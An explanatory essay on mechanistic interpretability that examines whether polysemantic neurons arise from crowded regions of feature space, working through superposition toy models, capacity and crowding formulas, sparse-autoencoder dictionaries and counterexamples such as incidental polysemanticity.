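# Polysemantic neurons and crowded regions of feature space: what the idea claims and how to test it

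## What neurons, features and crowded regions are

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds strongly to several things with no evident connection between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, have found such neurons in both image classifiers and language models. These neurons make networks harder to interpret. If every neuron stood for one thing, a person could label the neurons and work out from their connections how the network operates. That is still far off. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 was used to write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older language model GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in the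 neuron's activity.

One intuitive explanation for why some neurons respond to several properties of the input is their location. A network has to represent a great many properties, each as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it packs some of these directions close together. A neuron in a crowded region responds to several properties, and a neuron with room around it responds to one. This explanation makes two claims. The location claim is that crowding causes the mixed responses. The single-region claim, which usually goes unstated, is that a neuron has only one place in the space, so the same degree of crowding applies to everything it does. Testing either claim requires some precision about what a neuron is and which space it is in.

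### How a neuron reads and writes

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Its layers contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both components read the stream and add to it without overwriting it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the stream at any depth as the token's initial vector plus everything the components have added so far.

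A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Let x be the stream vector for one token, after a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A plain neuron has a read vector r and a write vector w, both as long as the stream, and a single number b, the bias. It computes its activation

a = σ(r · x + b)

and adds a times w to the stream. The dot product r · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when x points roughly the way r does. The function σ is the nonlinearity. In the simplest case it is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

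If the stream has only two numbers, x = (2, 3), and a neuron has r = (1, 0), b = −0.5 and w = (0, −1), then r · x + b = 1.5. The ReLU leaves this positive value unchanged, so a = 1.5 and the neuron adds (0, −1.5) to the stream. The neuron reads along the first axis and writes along the second. After training, r, b and w are the same for every input, and only a varies.

Many recent models, Llama and OLMo among them, have gated neurons instead. The common SwiGLU version, in the form that Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, work with, is

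a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

<ai_turn_1>
Here the neuron has two read vectors, the gate vector g and the linear vector u, and still one write vector. Swish resembles the ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.28. With x = (2, 3), g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the activation is about 5.3. Changing the 3 to −3 makes it about −5.3.
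</ai_turn_1>

The activation's sign determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its write vector w. In one of Gerstner and Schütze's illustrations, the gate vector detects that a verb should come next and the linear vector detects the word "review". The neuron is nearly inactive unless the context calls for a verb. When it does, the activation is positive if the stream points towards "review" and negative if it points away. A gated neuron can therefore push the stream strongly along either w or −w, whereas a ReLU neuron can push it in only one direction. Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both u and w doesn't change the neuron's behaviour.

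### Features and their overlap

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", to borrow examples from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Nobody has a definition that satisfies everyone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper behind much of this discussion, offered three working definitions and declined to insist on any. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. The usual model, and the one that talk of crowding needs, is linear: each feature i has a fixed direction vᵢ, and the network's internal vector is roughly a weighted sum

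h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the present input. There is good evidence that some representations do not have this form. "Crowded regions" can only ever describe the ones that do.

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. The explainer site AISafety.info uses the old name "grandmother neuron" for one that responds only to grandmothers, and contrasts it with a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars.

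Superposition means representing more features than a space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It kept all five when they were rarely active, arranged like the spokes of a regular pentagon. AISafety.info estimates that the number of features that fit into n neurons grows exponentially, roughly as exp(C·n), where C depends on how much overlap one allows, but adds that real networks may not reach that bound.

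Overlap causes interference, the false signal that one feature adds when someone reads another. Neighbouring spokes of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is about 0.31. If only feature 2 is on, at strength 1, reading feature 1 by a dot product with v₁ gives 0.31 instead of 0. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes this error, though it also turns a true 1 into 0.69. It fails when both neighbours of feature 1 are on at once, because together they contribute 0.62, so superposition is useful only if features are seldom on together.

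In a trained language model, nobody knows the directions in advance. The standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express the first one's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. It computes c = ReLU(Eh + b′) and rebuilds h as Dc. The columns of the matrix D are the learned directions, and training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of activity in c. An SAE with five entries in c, given enough vectors from the pentagon network, ought to recover the five spokes, but in a language model there are no known directions to check the result against. The known failures of SAEs that Shi and colleagues list include splitting one feature into several, and a count of neighbours would then include that feature several times.

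Crowding measures how many feature directions lie close to a chosen direction. Several formulas exist, and they weigh near and far neighbours differently. The pentagon's feature directions overlap, but they all have the same surroundings, so location could not explain why one neuron is cleaner than another. The location claim requires packing that is denser in some places than in others. Elhage and colleagues found something like this in larger toy networks, where the least important features began to overlap first as features became rarer, and the most important last. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly describes rare features as natural candidates for sharing directions in practice, and frequent ones as more likely to need clean directions.

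### Two meanings of "feature space"

A neuron can be located in two spaces, which Gerstner and Schütze call model space and MLP space. Model space is the residual stream, where a plain neuron is a pair of directions, r and w, and a gated neuron has three directions. MLP space is the space of the layer's hidden activations, where each neuron is a coordinate axis. In the smallest GPT-2, model space has 768 dimensions and each layer's MLP space has 3,072, one per neuron.

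Those axes are perpendicular by construction, and the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture marks out certain directions as special. A feature is a direction v in this space, and a neuron's part in it is the corresponding entry of v. Counting the features near a neuron's axis is therefore almost the same as counting the features the neuron responds to, so the location claim could become true by definition. It has content here only if crowding concerns how the features lie relative to one another. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) states the underlying point that superposition is a property of the representation space, not of individual neurons.

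Training sets the direction of a neuron's read vector r in the residual stream. The vector could point anywhere, including into a dense cluster of features or into a gap. Before the nonlinearity, the neuron's response to a feature with direction v is r · v. The write vector has its own direction, which can differ from the read vector's. For example, Gerstner and Schütze mention the possibility of a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin.

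Distance between features is less well defined in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can apply a linear transformation to word embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. The transformation leaves every product r · v unchanged but can move feature directions closer together or further apart. In a real transformer, layer normalisation removes most of this freedom and leaves roughly the rotations, which preserve angles. Measuring closeness by ordinary angles is still a choice, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* points out that the overlap between features depends on it. Crowding can also differ between the hidden activations and the stream. The write vectors map 3,072 dimensions into 768, so features that are far apart among the hidden activations can end up close together in the stream.

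The idea that features outnumber neurons and have to share them applies to the space of hidden activations. The idea that a neuron occupies a region, and could have occupied a different one, only makes sense in the residual stream. The single-region claim also requires the residual stream, at least where it concerns input and output, because a neuron in the space of hidden activations is a coordinate axis, which has no input and output sides to compare.

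### The two claims

According to the location claim, the neurons in a layer whose directions lie where features are densely packed respond to more unrelated features than the layer's other neurons, and the dense packing is the cause. The claim therefore predicts a correlation between how densely features are packed around a neuron's direction and how many unrelated features the neuron responds to. It also predicts that if one could make the features in that region less dense without changing the neuron's weights, the neuron would respond to fewer unrelated features.

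The single-region claim is that each neuron has one relevant region of feature space. On a strict reading, the same features are near the neuron's read and write vectors, and they are the relevant neighbours at both poles and at every strength of activation. The Ireland-to-Dublin neuron is a counterexample. On a looser reading, the neuron's surroundings need only be equally crowded in all these cases, even if the features differ. The looser reading is fairer to test, because describing a neuron as "in" a crowded region requires nothing more.

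Either claim can hold without the other. A neuron could read from a dense cluster of unrelated features and write into a gap. Its inputs may be mixed because of the cluster, which would fit the location claim, but the neuron has no single region. Another neuron could have its read and write vectors both along one spoke of the pentagon, with a bias of −0.31. It reads from and writes to the same crowded region, but it stays at zero whenever a neighbouring feature is active alone.

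| | Single-region claim true | Single-region claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Location claim true** | Crowding predicts polysemanticity about equally well whether one measures it at the read vector, at the write vector or at either pole. | Read-side crowding predicts how mixed a neuron's inputs are, and write-side crowding predicts how mixed its effects are. The two can disagree for the same neuron. |
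| **Location claim false** | Read-side and write-side crowding agree with each other, but neither has an effect on polysemanticity once one allows for other causes, such as the bias. | Crowding differs from one side or pole of a neuron to another, and none of the measurements explains polysemanticity. |

Suppose someone measures crowding only at the write vectors and finds no link to what the neurons respond to. That result refutes the location claim only if the single-region claim is true. If the single-region claim is false, crowding should have been measured at the read vectors.

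### Who holds the picture

Writers assume that neurons occupy dense or empty regions of feature space much more often than they argue for it. Elhage and colleagues come closest to an argument. They present their toy models as an explanation of why some neurons are monosemantic and others polysemantic, based on the sparsity and importance of features. Their theory is about which features get a dimension to themselves, and readers have to make the further step to dense or empty regions on their own. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

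Later statements tend to be shorter and more confident. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026), an applied paper, states without elaborating that superposition "necessarily leads to polysemantic neurons". Barez and colleagues title a diagram "Superposition implies polysemanticity", although they caution in the text that polysemantic neurons alone do not show that superposition is the cause. A diagram in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) comes closer to the location claim because it shows clean and mixed neurons side by side in a layer with more features than neurons. But it does not include density as a factor in which neurons stay clean. The popular version, as in the blog essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, starts from the fact that 1,000 neurons with one concept each could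 hold at most 1,000 concepts. This is a reason to expect packing somewhere, but it does not indicate which neurons will be affected.

*From Approximation to Emergence* emphasizes a different cause of polysemanticity, which is that the axes fixed by the architecture need not match the feature directions that training finds. This mismatch could occur as easily in an uncrowded space as in a crowded one. The most explicit discussion of crowding is in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which derives a "crowded, polysemantic background" from a mathematical model of the hidden activations.

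Some of the looseness comes from confusing two terms. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that many researchers and grantmakers treat polysemanticity, which is an observation, and superposition, which is one explanation of it, as the same thing. The paper adds that superposition probably does cause a substantial share of polysemanticity in practice. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each of the rival explanations contributes in a trained model.

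None of these statements commits its writer to the single-region claim. In accounts that treat neurons as coordinate axes, the question of an input region and an output region cannot arise. The claim seems to come from the spatial metaphor, when someone speaks of "the" region where a neuron sits. It is fairer to treat it as an unexamined assumption than as anyone's thesis.

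## How to measure how crowded a region is

Testing the location claim requires a numerical measure of crowding. The usual formulas come from toy models, where researchers choose the features and can read each feature's direction off the weights. These formulas were written for features, so applying them to neurons takes some care.

### The share of a dimension that a feature gets

Elhage and colleagues got the pentagon from a network that compresses a list x of feature values to h = Wx and rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

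In one set of runs, the network had 30 dimensions for 400 equally important features. It represented more of them as they became rarer, but the number of dimensions per represented feature did not fall smoothly. It stuck at 1, and then at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. To look behind this average, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a single feature as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

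where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator is near 1 for a feature that the network represents fully and 0 for one that it drops. The denominator adds up how much of every feature lies along the same direction.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use the name capacity and write

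Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

Shi and colleagues show that Dᵢ and the feature's capacity are equal by multiplying the numerator and denominator of Dᵢ by |wᵢ|². Each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

Suppose every direction has length 1. A feature alone on its axis overlaps only with itself, so its capacity is 1/1 = 1. In an antipodal pair, where two features point in exactly opposite directions, the dot product is −1 and its square is 1, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. This arrangement produces the sticking point at 1/2. In the pentagon, each feature has two others at 72 degrees, with squared cosines of about 0.095, and two at 144 degrees, with squared cosines of about 0.655. The denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so the capacity is 2/5. The five capacities add up to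 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

Capacity is a poor guide to how much error the overlap causes, because the formula counts negative interference in full even when a ReLU removes it. A ReLU removes it completely when only one feature is on, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as "free" in that case. In the pentagon, 1.31 of the 1.5 units of squared overlap come from the two features at 144 degrees, whose interference is negative.

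Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total and ask how training should divide it among features. If two features share dimensions, a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for both, since otherwise the network could improve by moving capacity from one to the other. A feature gets no capacity if adding a little to zero would reduce the loss by less than this, and it gets a dimension to itself if the reduction would still be larger than this at full capacity.

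They solve the problem exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The other ingredient is the kurtosis k, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. When k is above 3,

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. With k = 9, a feature whose importance is λ or more gets a full dimension, one at half of λ gets a third of a dimension, and one below a quarter of λ gets nothing. When k is 3 or less, sharing never helps and every feature gets all or nothing. Crowding in this model is therefore the fate of features of middling importance.

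### Why "regions" exist in the toy models

In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the features fell into groups, and each group occupied a subspace at right angles to the others. In one example, seven features share three dimensions, with five in a pentagon around the equator of a sphere and two at the poles. The two groups don't interfere with each other because every direction in the equatorial plane has a dot product of zero with the poles. The observed capacity was 2/5 for each feature on the equator and 1/2 for each feature at the poles. If all seven shared the space evenly, each would have a capacity of 3/7.

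Scherlis and colleagues call these groups blocks. They prove that any matrix W that uses all its capacity must consist of blocks, with the features balanced across the directions inside each one. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each and found that the networks used nearly all their capacity, falling slightly short when features were very sparse. They have verified this only in toy models.

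When features divide into blocks that occupy perpendicular subspaces, some regions can literally be more crowded than others. Suppose that one important feature has an axis to itself and five others form a pentagon in the plane perpendicular to it. The plane holds 2.5 features per dimension and the axis holds one. Adding a sixth feature to the plane would make the plane more crowded without affecting the axis. A region in this sense is a whole subspace, which is less intuitive than a neighbourhood on a map.

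Packing can also be uneven inside a block. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon active more often than the rest, the other four moved away from it. When they made it active less often, the other four moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

The number of regions depends on the network. The ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues formed many small blocks. In the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions end up in one large block, so the only possible regions are that block and dimensions that each represent a single feature. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry they found is partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and say that in some ways it seems "too elegant to be true".

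None of these networks has a privileged basis, because rotating the hidden layer and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged. The mix of features in a single hidden unit is therefore arbitrary. To prevent such rotations, Elhage and colleagues built a second version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx). They gave it five neurons and ten features of steadily decreasing importance, trained it 1,000 times at each setting and kept the best result.

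When features were active at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. When features were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. Two neurons were monosemantic at 15%, one at 12%, and none at 8% or below.

This is the best-known evidence that superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but its makers point out a weakness, which is that the hidden ReLU doesn't help the network, and the network gets around it whenever it can. The experiment also leaves a gap in the evidence for the location claim, because it did not vary how crowded a neuron's surroundings were while keeping everything else fixed. The shift from clean to mixed neurons happened between networks, as all features became rarer. Within a network, importance determined which features kept a neuron.

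### From features to a neuron's direction

Let v be a neuron's read vector rescaled to length 1. It need not point along any feature. The most direct way to carry crowding over is to keep the denominator of the capacity formula and put v in place of the feature:

crowding(v) = Σⱼ (v · wⱼ)².

If the feature directions also have length 1, each term is a squared cosine. A neuron pointing along a lone feature's axis scores 1.

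The main alternative is to use only close neighbours. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean cosine between a feature and its ten nearest features. The paper uses this measure to predict which features reappear in a retrained autoencoder, but one could also compute it for a neuron's direction.

The two formulas behave very differently in the plane of the pentagon. If v lies in the plane at an angle θ to a spoke, that spoke contributes cos²θ, which equals ½ + ½cos 2θ. Because the five spokes are evenly spaced, the five doubled angles are too, so their cosines sum to zero. The total is therefore 5/2 for every v in the plane. For example, a direction along a spoke scores 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5. A direction midway between two spokes is 36 degrees from two features, 108 degrees from two more and 180 degrees from the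 last, so it also scores 1.31 + 0.19 + 1 = 2.5.

Mathematicians call such an arrangement a tight frame. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) define it by the equation WWᵀ = A·I, where I is the identity matrix and A is a single number. In their example, three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, A = 3/2. The sum of squared cosines for v is vᵀWWᵀv, which equals A when v has length 1. For feature directions of length 1, A is the number of features divided by the number of dimensions.

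So the sum depends only on which block the neuron is in. Every neuron that reads from the plane has a sum of 2.5, whether it points straight at a feature or between two. If some of these neurons are more polysemantic than others, crowding measured this way can't explain the difference.

The score can also mislead when a neuron is not inside a block. For example, a direction at 45 degrees to both the plane and the lone feature's axis has half of its squared length in each, so its score is ½(2.5) + ½(1) = 1.75. This is an average of the two regions' densities, and no region of this model has that density. If seven features were spread evenly over four dimensions, every direction would also score 7/4 = 1.75, but that would be the density of a real region, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

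Training can produce similar neurons. In the second toy network of Elhage and colleagues, two neurons shared three features when features were active 20% to 50% of the time. Before the ReLU, the features pointed along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The last two are an antipodal pair, and the first is alone on a perpendicular axis. Each neuron's axis is at 45 degrees to the line through each feature and scores 1.5, halfway between 2 for the pair's axis and 1 for the lone feature's.

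The table compares the formulas on the pentagon and its perpendicular axis. It uses the two nearest neighbours instead of ten because there are only six features.

| Direction of the neuron | Sum of squared cosines | Mean cosine with the nearest two |
|---|---|---|
| Along the lone feature's axis | 1 | 0.50 |
| Along a spoke of the pentagon | 2.5 | 0.65 |
| Midway between two spokes | 2.5 | 0.81 |
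| Halfway between a spoke and the lone axis | 1.75 | 0.71 |

Unlike the sum, the nearest-neighbour measure distinguishes between neurons within the plane. It also ranks the halfway neuron as more crowded than the one along a spoke, based on the nearest two neighbours, while the sum ranks it as less crowded. Anyone who reports whether crowding predicts polysemanticity therefore has to say which formula they used, and should preferably try both.

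The nearest-neighbour measure also involves arbitrary choices, including the number of neighbours and whether to keep the sign of the cosine. Lim and colleagues use signed cosines, so a feature pointing the opposite way counts as the farthest neighbour, whereas *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses absolute values, which make it one of the nearest. Signed cosines suit a ReLU neuron, because an opposite feature only pushes it towards zero. A gated neuron can be strongly active along both v and −v, so it makes more sense to compute the measure separately for each.

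Both formulas rely on ordinary angles. Scherlis and colleagues offer a second definition of capacity, which first stretches the space until the features are spread equally in all directions. They leave open which definition is more useful for realistic models. The stretching removes all differences in crowding between neurons, because it makes WWᵀ the identity matrix, so the sum of squares is exactly 1 for every direction.

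### What the formulas need in a trained model

In a language model, the directions wⱼ have to come from a learned dictionary, usually the decoder columns of a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at the point where the neuron reads it. Using learned directions changes what the formulas measure in several ways.

In the toy models, a feature that the network drops has a vector of length zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. Lim and colleagues, like many others, fix the length of every decoder column at 1, so a dead column, one that never becomes active, counts as much as any other. In one of their settings, which allowed 256 active features per token, 69% of the columns were dead, compared with 0.17% in a setting with 64. A count of neighbours should therefore exclude dead columns.

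With columns of length 1, the sum of squared cosines, averaged over all possible directions, equals the number of columns divided by the number of dimensions. The autoencoders that Lim and colleagues use for the small model Pythia-70m have 8,192 columns in 512 dimensions, so the average is 16. Most of that comes from thousands of tiny overlaps. If a neuron had ten neighbours with a cosine of 0.5 each, which is a very tight cluster for such dictionaries, they would add only 2.5 to the sum. So a cluster that would dominate the nearest-ten measure can be hard to see in the sum.

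The average also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the experimenter picks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2. The stream has 768 dimensions, so if the columns have length 1, the average crowding of a direction goes from 1 to 128 while the model stays the same. Dividing each neuron's score by the average for its dictionary removes this effect. For the pentagon and the lone axis, where the average is 2, the scores of 2.5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.5.

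There is no equally simple correction for the nearest-neighbour measure. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) computed the mean cosine with the 50 nearest columns for refusal-related features in Gemma-2-2B. It was 0.194 in a dictionary of about 16,000 entries and 0.323 in one of about 65,000 for the same layer. The mean cosine with the single nearest column rose from 0.392 to 0.547. The experimenters selected features separately for each dictionary, so the two groups are not the same. But drawing more random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would raise the 50-neighbour figure only from about 0.06 to 0.07, which is far too little to explain the difference, so the larger dictionary does put more columns close together.

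A different comparison gives the opposite result. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes a fixed list of categories, each made up of words that begin with "a" and a particular second letter, and finds the best column for each category. The median cosine between these columns was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 entries and 0.008 in one of 131,072. The two results are compatible because a larger dictionary can give related concepts more distinct directions and also surround each of them with close variants. Larger dictionaries therefore look more crowded on some measures but not on others.

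The close variants often result from feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for question marks, full stops and commas. It also cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the entries in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. The rest are sparser versions of concepts already in the smaller one.

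Splitting could change whether a neuron counts as crowded. Suppose a neuron reads along the lone axis, and the dictionary replaces the lone feature with three variants, each with a cosine of 0.97 to the axis. The neuron's sum rises from 1 to 2.8, which is higher than the original score of the pentagon's plane, and the mean of its nearest two rises from 0.50 to 0.97. By either formula, a neuron with plenty of room now appears to be in the densest part of the space. Whether the variants should count as several features depends on what "unrelated" means, which the crowding formulas can't represent.

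Some splits don't inflate the count. If the dictionary instead builds the lone feature from two perpendicular columns, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the axis, and the sum of squared cosines stays at ½ + ½ = 1. A count of columns with a cosine above 0.8 would fall from one to zero. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the same effect on its feature scores: when a larger dictionary rebuilds one concept from two columns, each column gets only a fraction of the score a single column would have had.

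We partly know how common the worst cases are. Tight clusters can also arise when many columns cover a single curved feature, such as a quantity that varies continuously. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such clusters in Gemma-2-2B. The nearest neighbours were much closer than they would be for random directions, but only 10 to 100 columns in some of the dictionaries had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. Near-copies were more common in the image model Inception-v1. This suggests that moderate splitting is probably a bigger problem than duplication in language models.

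Longer training is unlikely to prevent splitting. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), splitting follows from the objective itself, because the best possible dictionary tends to have entries that can switch off separately. The strength of the penalty on activity matters, however. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained dictionaries on small networks for which the number of meaningful features has a known limit. As the dictionary grew, the number of features found kept growing when the penalty was weak, but levelled off when it was strong enough.

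The same paper argues that absolute counts depend on the dictionary but comparisons under identical settings remain valid. That is reasonable for comparing whole networks, but less so for the location claim, which compares neurons within one layer, because splitting need not affect all parts of the space equally. If a dictionary splits broad, frequent features more than narrow ones, the neurons that respond to broad features will appear more crowded than their neighbours under any single setting. A more convincing test would check that the ranking of neurons from least to most crowded stays roughly the same across dictionaries of several sizes.

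A measure of crowding should also give similar results when the dictionary is retrained from a different random seed. In Lim and colleagues' best setting, about 64% of the features reappeared in both of the other dictionaries trained from different seeds, and isolated features reappeared less often than crowded ones. Apparently empty regions are therefore the most likely to look different after retraining.

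## When crowding and polysemanticity come apart

Even if we could measure crowding perfectly, we could not tell from it which neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron can respond to several features in a space with plenty of room, or to only one in a crowded space. Most known examples are small constructions or toy networks, but each shows a factor other than location in feature space that a test on a real model has to measure or hold fixed.

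### Mixed responses with room to spare

Neurons can be polysemantic even when features aren't crowded. Suppose two features lie along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while neuron A reads along (0.707, 0.707) and neuron B along (0.707, −0.707). Neuron A receives 0.707 from each feature, and neuron B receives 0.707 from feature 1 and −0.707 from feature 2. The features don't overlap, so both have a capacity of 1. The sum of squared cosines is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for both neurons, the same as for a neuron that reads along one feature. Shi and colleagues use this kind of rotation to argue that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system, whereas superposition is a property of the feature directions. With more features, a neuron can respond to more of them without any crowding. A neuron at equal angles to 16 perpendicular features receives 0.25 from each, and its sum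 of squared cosines is still 1.

The nearest-neighbour measure gives a different result. Neuron A's mean cosine with its nearest two features is 0.71, higher than for a neuron along a spoke of the pentagon. The value is high because of the neuron's angle to the two features, which are at right angles to each other and so not densely packed. Someone who used only this measure would wrongly conclude that neuron A is crowded and therefore not a counterexample.

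Training could leave a neuron at such an angle. If no nonlinearity acts on the individual neurons, every rotation gives the same loss. A ReLU ought to favour neurons that line up with features, but the pressure is weak when features are sparse. If the two activations are a and b, a later layer can recover feature 1 as 1.41b and feature 2 as 1.41(a − b), exactly so whenever only one feature is on. If both are on at strength 1, then a = 1.41 and b = 0, and the later layer gets 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. With each feature on independently 1% of the time, that happens on one input in 10,000. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point that errors this rare create little pressure to align features with neurons, and that regularisation or gradient noise may outweigh it.

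*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a real neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boar. It attributes such responses to a change of basis, and adds that nonlinearities only partly concentrate meaning in individual neurons. This may be right, but crowding would explain the neuron's responses equally well. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing the directions of both features and of any features near them.

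Some computations, such as the essay's example of multiplication, require neurons that read a combination of features. A network can compute xy as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Some of these neurons read x + y, so they fire when either number is large. The two features aren't crowded, because they have two dimensions, but anyone who varied one number at a time would call the neurons polysemantic. One could object that x + y is the real feature. A commenter on the essay gives a similar case, in which a direction that tracks entropy rises both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix. These would look unrelated to someone who hasn't studied thermodynamics.

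In the essay's remaining cases, networks don't use feature directions. A network may represent some properties non-linearly. For example, scaling the activations of one layer in the image model InceptionV1 changed the meaning of what later layers represented. If representations were linear, scaling should change only the strength of each feature. People can also construct networks that store data in the individual digits of their weights and have no meaningful features. Crowding is undefined in both cases, so they would appear in a test as mixed neurons that crowding fails to predict. The essay argues that the digit-storing networks are too contrived for training to produce, and that the linear picture probably covers most of what networks do because linear probes and steering work so well.

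### Sharing a neuron by accident

Features can also end up on the same neuron by chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, studied an autoencoder with n features and at least as many neurons, so that every feature could have had its own. The network computes x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx), as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues but without biases, and each training input has exactly one feature on. The loss is

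Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| ]

where the sum over j leaves out i, and wᵢₖ is the weight that connects feature i to neuron k. The first term pushes each feature's direction towards length 1, and the next penalises positive overlap between features. The last term, with strength λ, is the main addition to the older model. It penalises activity in the hidden layer.

At the start, the weights are random and every feature is spread thinly over all the neurons. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate. Weights above a cutoff proportional to λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. The cutoff rises as wᵢ approaches length 1, eliminating more weights until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

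With n features and m neurons, two features have a 1/m chance of starting out with the same largest neuron, which makes about n²/2m such pairs in total. If the two weights have the same sign, the features overlap positively, and the overlap penalty soon drives one or both weights to zero. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the negative overlap, so no penalty separates the features. Half of the pairs have opposite signs, so about n²/4m neurons should end up with two features. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that this formula was fairly accurate in experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest of these networks and 4 for the largest. With 256 features, a network would need more than 16,384 neurons for the expected number to fall below one.

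This result undermines the idea that polysemanticity always comes from a shortage of room, but it weakens the location claim less. The two features that share a neuron are an antipodal pair, pointing in opposite directions along its axis. The sum of squared cosines there is 2, compared with 1 for a neuron with one feature. Crowding therefore identifies the polysemantic neurons perfectly, even though the network has spare room. However, this agreement is nearly true by definition in the space of hidden activations. Crowding also doesn't explain the mixed response, since chance produced both. The nearest-neighbour measure with signed cosines would miss the pair.

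The hidden units in this model have no nonlinearity of their own. With a ReLU, each unit would respond to only one of its two features, but a gated neuron could respond to both, with positive activations for one and negative activations for the other.

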